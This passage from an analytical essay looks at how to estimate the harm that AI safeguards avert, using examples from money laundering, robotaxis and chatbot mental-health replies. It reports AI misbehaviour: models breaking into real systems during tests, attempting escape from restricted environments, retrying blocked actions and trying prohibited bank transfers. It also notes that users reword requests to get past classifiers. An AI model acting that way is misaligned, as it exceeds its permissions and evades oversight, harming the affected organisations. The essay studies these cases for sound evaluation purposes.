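Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how many people are willing to spend that long. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

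Safeguards increase the time a user needs to reach a given chance of success. If a novice using the model without safeguards has a 5% chance of success after three months, and getting past the safeguards takes another two months, the novice reaches the same 5% chance after five months. The table uses invented figures to show the effect of a two-month delay on 100 attempts a year.

| Illustrative group | People | Success with no AI | Success with bare AI | Success with safeguarded AI |
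|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up after 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Give up after 3 months | 30 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Give up after 12 months | 10 | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Expected successes a year | | 1.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

With safeguards, people who persist for 3 months get as far as they would have in 1 month without them, and people who persist for 12 months get as far as they would have in 10. The safeguards avert 2.0 successful attacks a year compared with releasing the model without them, but releasing it with safeguards still adds 0.8 a year compared with not releasing it.

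Nearly all the averted attacks (1.8 of 2.0) would have come from people who give up within three months. The safeguards barely affect the most persistent people, who account for most of the remaining attacks.

### What the model takes on trust

The result therefore depends heavily on how long people persist. If 40 of the 100 people kept going for a year, with 30 in each of the other groups, the safeguards would prevent 23% of the successes expected with the bare model, down from 49%. The release would add 3.2 successful attacks a year, four times the earlier estimate.

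Nobody has data on the patience of people planning mass-casualty attacks, so this distribution must come from expert judgement. Experts did badly on an easier question about the laboratory trial. In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups' success and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear. This is only one case, but those predictions could be checked within months, which is unlikely to be possible for a forecast of how long terrorists persist.

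The paid testers are also imperfect stand-ins for offenders. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than a typical novice, earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company. Skilled testers will get past the safeguards sooner than most offenders would, which makes averted harm look smaller. Other differences make the safeguards look stronger in testing than they are in use. Testers can get bored, and they have to obey the law, so specialists must estimate how much time an offender could save by breaking it. Once the system is public, far more people will look for weaknesses, and one person who finds a way through can share it with everyone else. Evidence about real offenders could show which errors are larger, but *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, notes that assessments of how offenders behave on AI platforms are still uncommon.

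The model also uses the same number of attempts in all three worlds, so it leaves out deterrence and underestimates the harm averted.

Clymer and colleagues designed the model, which they call a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", to show that risk is acceptably low, so they recommend cautious inputs. But cautious inputs can exaggerate averted harm. If a developer isn't sure whether there are 100 attempts a year or 200 and enters 200 to be safe, the risk added by the release doubles from 0.8 attacks to 1.6, but the number of attacks averted also doubles, from 2.0 to 4.0. A developer that wants credit for averting harm should use its best guess or a low one.

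### Safeguards tested one at a time

Developers often test safeguards separately, as Clymer and colleagues do with account bans. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the method by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that testing everything at once is often impractical. The developer then has to combine the results, which is difficult when safeguards miss the same requests. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of dangerous requests will together let 1% through if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if both miss the same requests.

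*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared predictions of this kind with measurements of seven safeguards working together. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the combined safeguards than predicted from their separate scores. The system also wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. Four of the seven safeguards left the model's response to almost every attack unchanged, so a company that listed all seven would have misled people about how well protected the system was.

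*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how researchers test attacks on safeguards, points out that even scores for the whole system compare answers with a written standard and don't measure whether the answers could help someone do harm. A classifier could raise its score from 90% to 99% by blocking information found in any university library, while preventing almost no harm.

A more useful test would give people a complete harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and compare how many finish it with all the safeguards on and with one switched off. The result still depends on which other safeguards are running. If two classifiers block the same requests, switching off just one will make no difference, and a company that tested them only this way could wrongly conclude that it could safely remove both.

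## Finding a comparison group

Paid testers can show how much a safeguard slows someone down, but not what real offenders do when it blocks them. Evidence about real offenders has to come from a comparison group, meaning people or places that resemble those under the safeguard but don't have it. Economists have looked for such groups in money laundering, because countries tightened their rules against it at different times.

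### The change here minus the change there

The most common method, difference-in-differences, measures the change in a place where a rule took effect and subtracts the change over the same period in a place where it did not. For example, an AI company might start checking users' identities in one country but not in its neighbour.

| Illustrative country | Scam complaints, year before | Scam complaints, year after | Change |
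|---|---|---|---|
| With identity checks | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 (10%) |
| Without identity checks | 800 | 1,040 | +240 (30%) |

Complaints rose after the checks began, but they rose faster next door, perhaps because scammers everywhere had better tools. A before-and-after comparison would leave out that difference and make the checks look ineffective. The checks averted 140 complaints if the first country would also have had 240 more without them, or 200 if it would have had 30% more.

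Researchers choose between these versions by checking whether complaints in the two countries used to grow by similar amounts or by similar percentages. Even a perfect match in earlier years can't prove that complaints would have kept growing alike. If the neighbour's police opened a website for reporting scams that year, complaints there would jump, and the identity checks would look more effective than they were.

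### Crime after a FATF assessment

A country that tightens its rules because crime is rising is a poor test of those rules, since crime might have kept rising or fallen without them. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny avoid this problem in *No Country for Dirty Money?* by using FATF's timetable. FATF assesses each country about once a decade and sets the order at the start of each round, mostly by repeating the previous order. A poor score brings a country's next assessment forward slightly, but its wealth, size and trade don't predict when it is assessed.

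The assessments change what countries do. FATF's ratings run from 1 to 4, and the average country's rating rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points during the three-year assessment periods but by only 0.07 over the seven years between them. Fracassi and colleagues matched each assessed country with five countries that FATF was not assessing at the time and that had similar wealth, population and past ratings, then compared the two groups over the period from two years before each assessment to four years after it.

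Detected cases of money laundering rose by 31% in assessed countries relative to the others, or by 37% in a later version of the study. The researchers suggest that banks may have become better at spotting laundering, or that governments may have enforced existing laws more strictly because FATF was watching. Neither explanation implies that laundering fell.

Reuter argued in *Anti-money laundering overkill?* that the system should be judged by how much it reduces the crimes that produce dirty money, such as drug trafficking and corruption. Fracassi and colleagues looked for such a reduction and found no significant change in recorded corruption, bribery or fraud, in heroin and cocaine prices, in overdoses, or in human trafficking prosecutions and victims.

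They did find that trade fell by about 4% and foreign investment rose by about 8%. In the later version, they add that trade fell mainly in the kinds of goods that launderers favour for fake invoices. Some of the lost trade may therefore have been laundering, although honest firms selling the same goods would have faced the same extra checks.

### What a null result leaves open

Fracassi and colleagues give four reasons not to treat the missing fall in crime as proof of failure:

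1. Failing to find a statistically significant effect doesn't show that there was none.
2. Stricter rules may deter some crimes and uncover others, so the number of recorded crimes could stay the same while the true number fell.
3. Crime data are noisy enough to hide a real change.
4. Four years may be too short for governments to pass and enforce new rules and for criminals to respond.

The second reason applies well to fraud and corruption, which are recorded only when somebody detects them. It applies less well to overdose deaths and drug prices, since better policing of banks doesn't cause more deaths to be recorded.

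Drug markets pose a different problem because even a very successful anti-laundering policy would barely change them. Reuter and Truman, quoted in Public Accountant, call doubling the cost of laundering "a massive achievement" but calculate that it would raise street prices by only about 1.25%.

Levi and Reuter explain that estimates of total American spending on drugs were so imprecise that even a 25% fall over five years would have been hard to detect. One research group estimated the 1998 retail price of cocaine in the United States at $132, and another estimated it at $190.

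An effect too small to detect can still be worth having. If a 1.25% price rise reduced overdose deaths by 1% in a country with 20,000 a year, it would save 200 lives annually. Both death figures are illustrative. Researchers can make a null result more useful by reporting which effects it rules out, as with uplift trials.

The FATF comparison also concerns a fairly small change. Countries in both groups already had money-laundering laws, and the assessed countries improved theirs by less than half a point on a four-point scale. Even a precise estimate of zero would be weak evidence about what would happen if banks stopped monitoring altogether.

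### When the harm moves into the comparison group

Displacement can make a comparison badly misleading. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 money launderers and one country tightens its rules. In response, 40 of its launderers give up and 60 move to the other country. The first country now has 900 and the second has 1,060, so the difference-in-differences estimate is that the rules removed 160 launderers, when they removed only 40. If the 60 had moved to a third country outside the study, the estimate would be 100, which is still far too high.

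The effect on other crimes depends on whether the criminals move or only their money does. If drug dealers stay where they are and send their money to a laxer country, drug crime at home continues, and a comparison correctly shows no fall. If the dealers leave too, crime at home falls and the comparison exaggerates the benefit to the world. Levi and Reuter mention anecdotes of Irish drug traffickers moving to Britain and the Netherlands after Ireland began seizing criminals' assets more aggressively, but nobody had worked out what share of traffickers stayed.

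Colella, Maskus and Peri provide better evidence in a study summarised in RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home*. Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and other Caribbean havens began tightening their rules in 2009, after a round of assessments. The economists used leaked company records to find which American counties had the most links to these havens before then, and compared them with counties that had fewer.

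Offshore links fell by 3% in the exposed counties, while the number of local businesses rose by about 0.6%. Scaled up nationally, that is roughly 47,000 extra businesses worth $14 billion. The new firms were concentrated in cash-heavy trades and had few workers but high revenue per worker, as front companies often do. People also bought more property with cash. The effects were strongest in counties with drug trafficking.

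None of this is direct evidence of laundering. The exposed counties included major financial centres, which may have recovered differently from the 2008 financial crisis. But a faster recovery would not easily explain why the extra firms had so few employees, so displacement seems more likely. It is less clear how much of the money moved. Università della Svizzera italiana's *Money laundering* (2025) compares the $14 billion with about 10% of the annual American drug market, but a business's value is different from the amount of money that passes through it in a year.

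A government that studied only the Caribbean would have seen the offshore links fall and might have declared success. An AI company will make the same mistake if it studies only its own platform and the scammers it bans continue with another model.

### The verdict on bank monitoring

Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that money laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. They blame governments that never implemented parts of the system, weak regulators, and major banks that repeatedly failed to do what the law required. Bullough, in *Systemic rot, the launderers at ‘Buckingham Palace’ & zombie trusts*, quotes their article's blunter statement that the system's failure to reduce laundering or the crimes behind it "is uncontested".

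The comparisons don't fully support that sentence. Nobody could have detected a modest fall in crime, so its absence from the data is weak evidence. Launderers' prices are an imperfect guide too. Levi and Reuter point out that when the police pose as launderers to catch customers, demand falls and so does the price, even though laundering has become riskier. The banks' conduct is stronger evidence. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?*, almost every large American and western European bank has paid fines for violations. A safeguard that its operators often ignore probably prevents less than its designers intended.

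Nazzari and Reuter do credit the system with helping investigators. In American cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers, banks' reports often supplied extra details or corroborated other evidence. A British study from 2003, which Levi and Reuter describe, found that at least 6% of a sample of reports, and on the most favourable reading a third, led to a result such as a prosecution or a seizure of cash. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also says in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) that banks' reports help investigators, but the paper's subtitle calls for better information on effectiveness.

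The reports may help investigators without averting harm, because the police might have caught the same traffickers anyway, only later or at greater expense. Testing this would require comparing similar investigations with and without access to the reports. An AI company that refers users to the police needs the same kind of comparison before it can count an arrest as harm averted.

### Introducing a safeguard in stages

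An AI company can create a comparison group because it rarely has to launch a safeguard everywhere on the same day and can choose the order of the launches at random. A bank regulator usually has to wait for events to produce a comparison.

A company with a new scam classifier could launch it in two of 12 languages each month for six months. Until the last launch, it could compare scams in the languages already covered with scams in the rest. Staggering the launch by language works better than staggering it by the user's country, because scammers often target people abroad, but a scam written in Polish mostly reaches people who read Polish.

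The company would need monthly complaints from banks, the police or consumer agencies, sorted by the language of the scam and going back at least a year. Its own count of blocked messages would be useless because launching the classifier raises that count.

If Polish scammers switch to a rival's model, their victims still complain, so the comparison correctly doesn't count those scams as prevented. A bigger problem arises if the scammers switch to victims who speak a language still waiting for the classifier, because this adds scams to the comparison group and makes the classifier look more effective than it is. The company should therefore check whether scams in the waiting languages jump after each launch.

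Delaying a safeguard in some languages is easy to defend when engineers need the time to test it in each language anyway, but much harder when the safeguard is finished, the harm is serious, and the only reason to wait is to keep a comparison group. The comparison also ends when the last languages are covered, so it can miss effects that take years to appear.

### Leaving a random few unblocked

A random holdout gives a more direct answer. The company picks a small share of the people it would have blocked, lets them continue, and sees what happens.

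Payment companies have let a small random share of suspicious payments through to learn how many are fraudulent, which they usually find out when cardholders dispute the charges. If a company blocks every suspicious payment, it never learns which ones were legitimate. Michael Manapat, then at the payments firm Stripe, explained the method in a talk called *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*.

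Social networks have run similar trials with milder measures. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes an experiment in which Twitter prompted some users to think again before posting something offensive and did not prompt a control group. The prompted users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets.

An AI company could try a holdout with fake product reviews. Suppose that it identifies 100,000 people who appear to be writing them, blocks 99,000 and leaves a random 1,000 alone. A shopping site then reports how many in each group posted fake reviews over the next month. The figures are invented:

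| Illustrative group | People | Share who posted fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99,000 | 3% |
| Left unblocked | 1,000 | 5% |

Blocking stopped about 1,980 people, or 2% of those blocked, from posting fake reviews. Because the unblocked group is small, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 640 to 3,320. The 3% who posted fake reviews despite being blocked presumably used another tool or wrote them by hand. The comparison therefore accounts for displacement, as long as the shopping site can track people and not just their accounts with the AI company. Without the site's records, the company would see its blocked users disappear and assume they had all stopped.

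A holdout measures only the effect of blocking people who attempt misuse. It doesn't capture deterrence, since people who never try because they expect to be blocked are in neither group.

The experiment would let about 20 extra people post fake reviews, which would do most shoppers little harm. Nobody should run it with requests for help with a weapon, or with scams that could empty a pensioner's savings account, because the victims would not have agreed to take part. For more serious harms, the company can keep its existing safeguards and add a new one for randomly chosen customers, such as a phone call to check the identity of those who seem suspicious. If nobody yet knows whether the extra check works, the control group isn't losing any protection that the company knows to be valuable.

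### Either side of the cut-off

Many classifiers give each request a score and block those above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.80, a request that scores 0.79 goes through and one that scores 0.81 is blocked, although the two are probably about equally dangerous. Comparing what the senders of requests just above and just below the cut-off do next shows the effect of blocking, and the company doesn't have to remove protection from anyone.

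Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) used this method on 412 million Facebook comments in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. When Facebook's system automatically deleted a comment in a short thread, people broke the rules less often afterwards, including people other than the comment's author. Hiding comments instead of deleting them had little effect. The researchers measured rule-breaking by counting later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so their results leave out any rule-breaking that the system missed.

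The method fails if people can choose which side of the cut-off they fall on. Nershi (2025) found in *How strong are international standards in practice?* that customers of cryptocurrency exchanges did this. Under FATF's standards, exchanges were supposed to screen customers who traded at least $1,000 or €1,000. Some countries applied that threshold, others required exchanges to screen everyone, and a few had no rules yet.

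Nershi collected trades over about two months in 2020 and sorted them into $10 slices. She fitted a smooth curve to the slices away from the threshold, used it to predict how many trades should fall in the $100 just below, and compared that with the actual number. Exchanges with a threshold had too many trades just under it. By the article's formula, the excess ranged from roughly 20–30% of the expected number to about 80% for Bitcoin trades in yen. (The text describes these as two to eight times as many trades, but the formula divides the excess in all ten slices by the expected number in only one.)

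Exchanges that screened everyone had no such excess of trades just below $1,000, and neither did exchanges without rules. When exchanges in the British Virgin Islands introduced a threshold during the study, the share of trades just below it rose. Screening was free and customers had to go through it only once, so many of those who avoided it probably had something to hide, though some may have just valued their privacy.

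A study of customers just above and just below $1,000 would have compared people who didn't mind screening with people who had avoided it. AI users can't see a classifier's score, but they can reword a request until it gets through. A company should therefore group people by the score of their first request, whatever they try later, and check for an unusually large number of requests just below the cut-off.

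The comparison would also require data on what both flagged and unflagged people went on to do, for example from matching accounts to scam complaints. That means tracking people the classifier did not flag, most of whom did nothing wrong, so privacy is the main ethical constraint. An independent body could do the matching and return only totals. As with a holdout, the complaints would include scams that blocked users carried out with other tools, if the body could link those scams to the same people.

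The result applies only to borderline requests. If blocking prevents one scam per 100 people at a score of 0.80, it might prevent 30 per 100 at 0.99, or none if requests scoring that high come mainly from researchers testing the system.

### When safeguards fail by accident

When a safeguard breaks, it can give the company a comparison group that it would never have created on purpose. For example, Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without biological-weapons classifiers for 11 months, though the contractors were too few and too unlike the public to reveal much about rare attackers.

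Most outages are shorter, which makes their effect on rare harms hard to measure. In the opening illustration, a company's system causes 110 frauds a year with safeguards and 150 without them. A six-hour outage would raise the expected number of frauds from 0.08 to 0.10. To measure an effect over so short a period, the company would need to study a far more common harm, such as spam, using outside records that give the hour each message was sent.

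Measurements taken during brief outages also tend to underestimate what safeguards do, because few would-be offenders notice that the protection is down, and those it normally deters stay away. If word does spread, people may rush in with requests they would otherwise have taken to another model, so misuse rises on one platform and falls elsewhere. If a flood of malicious requests causes the classifier to crash, the outage coincides with the peak in misuse, and the company would wrongly attribute the entire flood to the missing classifier.

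Analysing a safeguard outage afterwards raises few ethical problems beyond the privacy of the logs, because nobody chose to remove the protection. The company still has to repair the safeguard as soon as it can, even if another week without it would have produced better data.

### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal removed the models along with their safeguards, so it isn't a natural experiment on the safeguards alone. A fall in crime during those 19 days would suggest that the models had been adding to harm despite their safeguards, but it wouldn't show how much more harm they would have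 done without them.

In the opening illustration, a withdrawal could reveal at most the difference between 100 frauds a year without the system and 110 with the system and its safeguards. It would not show the 40 frauds that the safeguards averted. The match with the no-release baseline isn't exact either, because people may have kept instructions or code they obtained before June 12.

Nineteen days is also a short time, in which investigators would expect 5.7 frauds at a rate of 110 a year and 5.2 at 100 a year. To distinguish this 9% fall from chance, they would need about 500 frauds in the period, even if they knew the normal rate exactly and nothing else changed. A fraud that began with a conversation in May might not lead to a complaint until July.

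The withdrawal is more promising as a test of displacement. Suppose investigators already knew of 50 scam operations that used the two models, and could follow their websites and payment accounts through June. If the scams continued at the same rate, the operators probably had good substitutes, and banning them from Claude would prevent little harm. If the scams slowed and then recovered in July, access to those models mattered, and a ban that kept the operators out would probably prevent some harm. Investigators would need to compare these operations with similar ones that used other companies' models, in case all scams slowed in late June.

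They would also have to look at defenders. Security teams that used the models to find software flaws lost access on the same day, so any harm avoided by cutting off attackers has to be weighed against the harm from attacks that succeeded because a flaw stayed open 19 days longer.

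## Estimating accidents and harm to users averted

An AI agent that deletes the wrong folder usually has no reason to hide it, and the owner of the folder will often complain. An AI company also knows how many tasks its agents carried out, so it can calculate the number of accidents per task. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for misuse, because nobody knows how many people would like to commit fraud or build a weapon.

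This advantage is smaller when the victims don't notice the harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion. Public records have gaps too. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) points out that the AI Incident Database, the most comprehensive collection of such cases, relies on journalists and so over-represents whatever attracts attention. The database also leaves out harms that build up gradually, such as students learning less because they depend on AI.

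### How many clean tasks are enough

Suppose an agent has completed n tasks without an accident. If the true accident rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A company therefore needs 30,000 tasks without an accident to show that accidents happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000. An agent can complete these in days, whereas a count of years without a terrorist attack grows by only one a year. But the tasks have to resemble the ones customers will set, and 300 repeats of the same 100 tasks are much weaker evidence than 30,000 different ones. Reviewers also have to notice the accidents. If they would catch only half, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

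To find out whether a safeguard is keeping accidents rare, the company has to compare tasks done with and without it. If the safeguard halves accidents and both groups have the same number of tasks, the company needs enough tasks to expect about 46 accidents without the safeguard and 23 with it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If 1 in 10,000 tasks has an accident without the safeguard, that means 460,000 tasks in each group. Larger effects are easier to detect, so about a dozen expected accidents would be enough for a safeguard that prevents 90% of them.

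### 271 million miles without a driver

The best-developed estimate of this kind is for driverless cars. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, compares its cars' crashes with those human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Crashes averted |
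|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |

The last column is the difference between the two rates multiplied by the distance. For injuries, (3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 = 841.

Waymo's crashes come from reports that the company must file with the US road safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Matching the locations matters because human drivers' injury crash rates range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

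People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises its benchmark injury-crash rate for human drivers, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56. The estimated reduction would fall from 82% to 74%, but the number of crashes averted would fall much further, from 841 to about 510. The count therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate of under-reporting, which Waymo acknowledges may differ between cities.

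The count also assumes that people would otherwise have driven every one of those miles. If half the miles replaced human driving and the other half were extra travel (an illustrative split), Waymo would have averted about 330 injury crashes. At Waymo's rates, the cars would increase injuries overall only if they drove more than five miles for every human mile they replaced.

### What independent researchers found

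The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, took the opposite approach to unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than adding missing crashes to the human total. They read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged that only 22% were, or might have been, serious enough to report.

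That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample was small. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. Two different ways of handling the missing reports thus give similar results for injuries, which is good evidence that the benefit is real.

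However, both are weakened by their reliance on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that the operators write themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read such reports and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7. Jang concludes that the model had picked up the operators' framing. Human readers may be harder to sway, but Jang didn't test them.

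Jang also found that 87 of 167 more serious driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car. Someone was hurt in 14% of those, compared with 44% of the crashes with a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so a lower injury count doesn't necessarily show that the car drives well. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbags also fell by 82%. This is convincing evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the improvement.

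Other critics object to the choice of benchmark. Gizmodo notes that Waymo employees helped write much of the research and that most of the driving was in cities, whereas about a quarter of human driving is on highways and freeways. The benchmark leaves out freeways too, so the lack of freeway driving limits where the result applies but doesn't undermine it for city streets. The benchmark also includes drunk and drowsy drivers. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

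Even Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to say much about deaths. American traffic kills more than 40,000 people a year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles, so we would expect three or four deaths if humans drove Waymo's distance. Because the human rate is known almost exactly, detecting a halving of the death rate would require about 26 expected deaths instead of 46, but that still means about 2 billion miles of driving.

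Makers of AI agents would find such a comparison harder. Miles of city driving are roughly alike, but a "task" can be anything from booking a flight to reorganising a company's database. Police also record car crashes but not how often human assistants delete the wrong files, so the human error rate is harder to estimate. AI companies could at least publish the number of tasks alongside the number of accidents. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors don't share their mileage, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates.

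The estimate of 841 crashes is also for the whole car, so it doesn't show how many crashes any one safety feature prevented. Comparing an AI system with the no-release baseline has the same limitation for individual safeguards.

### Blocked actions as near misses

Companies with too few accidents to compare can study near misses, events that would have caused harm if a safeguard or chance had not stopped them. AI agents produce many possible near misses, because software can block an action, such as a payment above a limit, and record the attempt.

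Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two older open-weight models in a simulated bank that prohibited transfers above $1,000, including larger sums split into smaller transfers. When Llama 3.1 could only write text, it never gave advice that broke the rule. When it could make transfers, it often tried to break the rule. In scenarios that required some arithmetic first, it attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases when the bank blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% when the bank let them through.

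The 41% comes from the version of the bank that blocked nothing, so blocking can't explain why the figure is lower, although Yu and colleagues interpret the gap as violations that the bank's enforcement suppressed. The figure is better read as an estimate of what happens without the safeguard. On that reading, the block prevented violations in 41% of cases, and a company that counted every blocked attempt as a prevented violation would claim twice as many.

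The researchers designed the scenarios as stress tests and expect lower rates in routine use, so neither percentage is a forecast for real banks. The same model's violation rate was 12% when the appeals were to an emergency instead of to arithmetic.

Preventing a violation may not prevent damage, either. Suppose a customer's agent breaks a rule by splitting a $2,000 payment to a builder into two payments of $1,000, and a safeguard blocks both. If the customer owes the builder $2,000, the block only delays the payment. If the agent misread an invoice for $200, the block saves the customer $1,800, unless the builder would have returned the extra money.

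The table follows an invented month of blocked actions down to the accidents averted.

| Illustrative step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Actions blocked | 10,000 |
| Separate tasks, after removing repeated attempts | 2,000 |
| Tasks in which the action would have worked | 1,000 |
| Those in which the user would not have wanted the result | 100 |
| Those in which nobody could have undone it cheaply | 20 |
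| Those in which the agent did not do the same damage another way | 18 |

A company can estimate most of these steps by examining a random sample of blocked actions. It can repeat each action in a copy of the customer's system with the block removed, ask the customer whether they would have wanted the result, and check whether a backup existed. It also has to track what the agent did after it was blocked.

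Anthropic's work on its test incidents shows why that last step matters. Anthropic applied a safeguard from its coding product to the recorded actions and found it would have denied 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's. In limited reruns, Mythos 5 often tried something similar after a block, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack. Mythos 5's repeated attempts would therefore inflate a count of blocks, just as scammers who keep opening new accounts inflate a count of bans.

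### Seven runs in 481 million, or 82%

The incidents show how much test rates and real-world rates can differ. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found that models had entered real systems in six of them, across three incidents. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The tests ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's released products, as is usual for such tests.

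In August the company found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. It also simulated the situation to see how often its models would take a severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs.

| What the rate describes | Rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful runs among all transcripts searched | 7 in 481 million, or 1 in 69 million |
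| Harmful runs in the first review of cybersecurity tests | 6 in 141,006, or 1 in 23,500 |
| Mythos 5 in the simulated version | 82% |

None of these figures measures how often Claude would do such things for customers. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no occasion to attack anyone, while the simulation always gave it a task it could not complete within the rules and an automated tester trying to provoke bad behaviour. To estimate a real-world rate from the 82%, Anthropic would have to multiply it by how often customers' tasks create similar conditions, which it says it doesn't know. If they arose in one task in a million, a model that behaved harmfully in 82% of those tasks would do so about once in 1.2 million tasks, before counting any safeguards that stopped it. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

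The simulation may also misrepresent how the model behaves once the conditions arise. In every harmful run, the models wrote that they believed at least part of the situation was fake. Some might have been more careful with real systems, though Mythos 5 was not careful enough in the actual incident.

The errors in such tests may not cancel out even when the tests are used only to compare models, because the size of the difference can depend on the test. Mythos 5.1, a later version, acted harmfully in 33% of runs of the same simulation, a 60% reduction from Mythos 5. In a second test, of whether models would try to break out of a restricted environment, the rate fell from 59% to zero. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did much better than Mythos 5 in the first test (27%) but worse in the second (70%). A company estimating how many accidents its newer training had averted would get a different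 answer from each test.

Anthropic's testing before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. The tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The main weakness of the 3 ÷ n rule in practice is that a clean record puts an upper bound on the accident rate only for the kinds of task in the record, and an accident may come from a kind that nobody thought to include.

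### How many users are in crisis

Some people who talk to chatbots are thinking about suicide or losing touch with reality, and a bad reply could make things worse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users at more than 900 million. If the earlier percentages still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week in the first group and 630,000 in the second.

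These figures are uncertain because the conversations are so rare. If the detection system wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users (an illustrative figure), a third of the 0.15% would be false positives. OpenAI warns of this problem and says its estimates may change materially. The estimates also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because they count people who may be in crisis, most of whom might have been in crisis without it.

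OpenAI also estimated that a model update in October 2025 made replies that fell short of its guidelines less common in real conversations. The estimated reduction was 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for other mental health emergencies, and about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

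In the company's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, undesired replies about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, compared with a 65% reduction in real use. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from an older one, GPT-4o. They agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was undesirable, so any measured improvement depends partly on who grades the replies.

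A later OpenAI update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), also reports an improvement without giving the starting rate. It says safe replies in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. A rise from 40% to 60% would mean unsafe replies fell by a third, while a rise from 60% to 90% would mean they fell by three-quarters.

### From better replies to fewer people harmed

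Estimating how many people are spared harm by a drop in undesired replies requires knowing how such a reply affects the person who reads it. Suppose that 1 million people in crisis use a chatbot, and an update cuts the number who receive an undesired reply from 20,000 to 7,000. If each such reply adds 1 in 1,000 to the reader's risk of serious self-harm, the update prevents about 13 cases. If it adds 1 in 100,000, the update probably prevents none. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has published nothing that helps to choose between the two risk estimates.

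Undesired replies also differ in how dangerous they are. One might omit a helpline number, while another might encourage someone to act. An update could remove 65% of undesired replies, nearly all of them mild, and leave the most dangerous ones in place. Some replies that satisfy the guidelines could also do harm. For example, a person who had found the conversation comforting might feel dismissed by a list of phone numbers and stop confiding in anyone.

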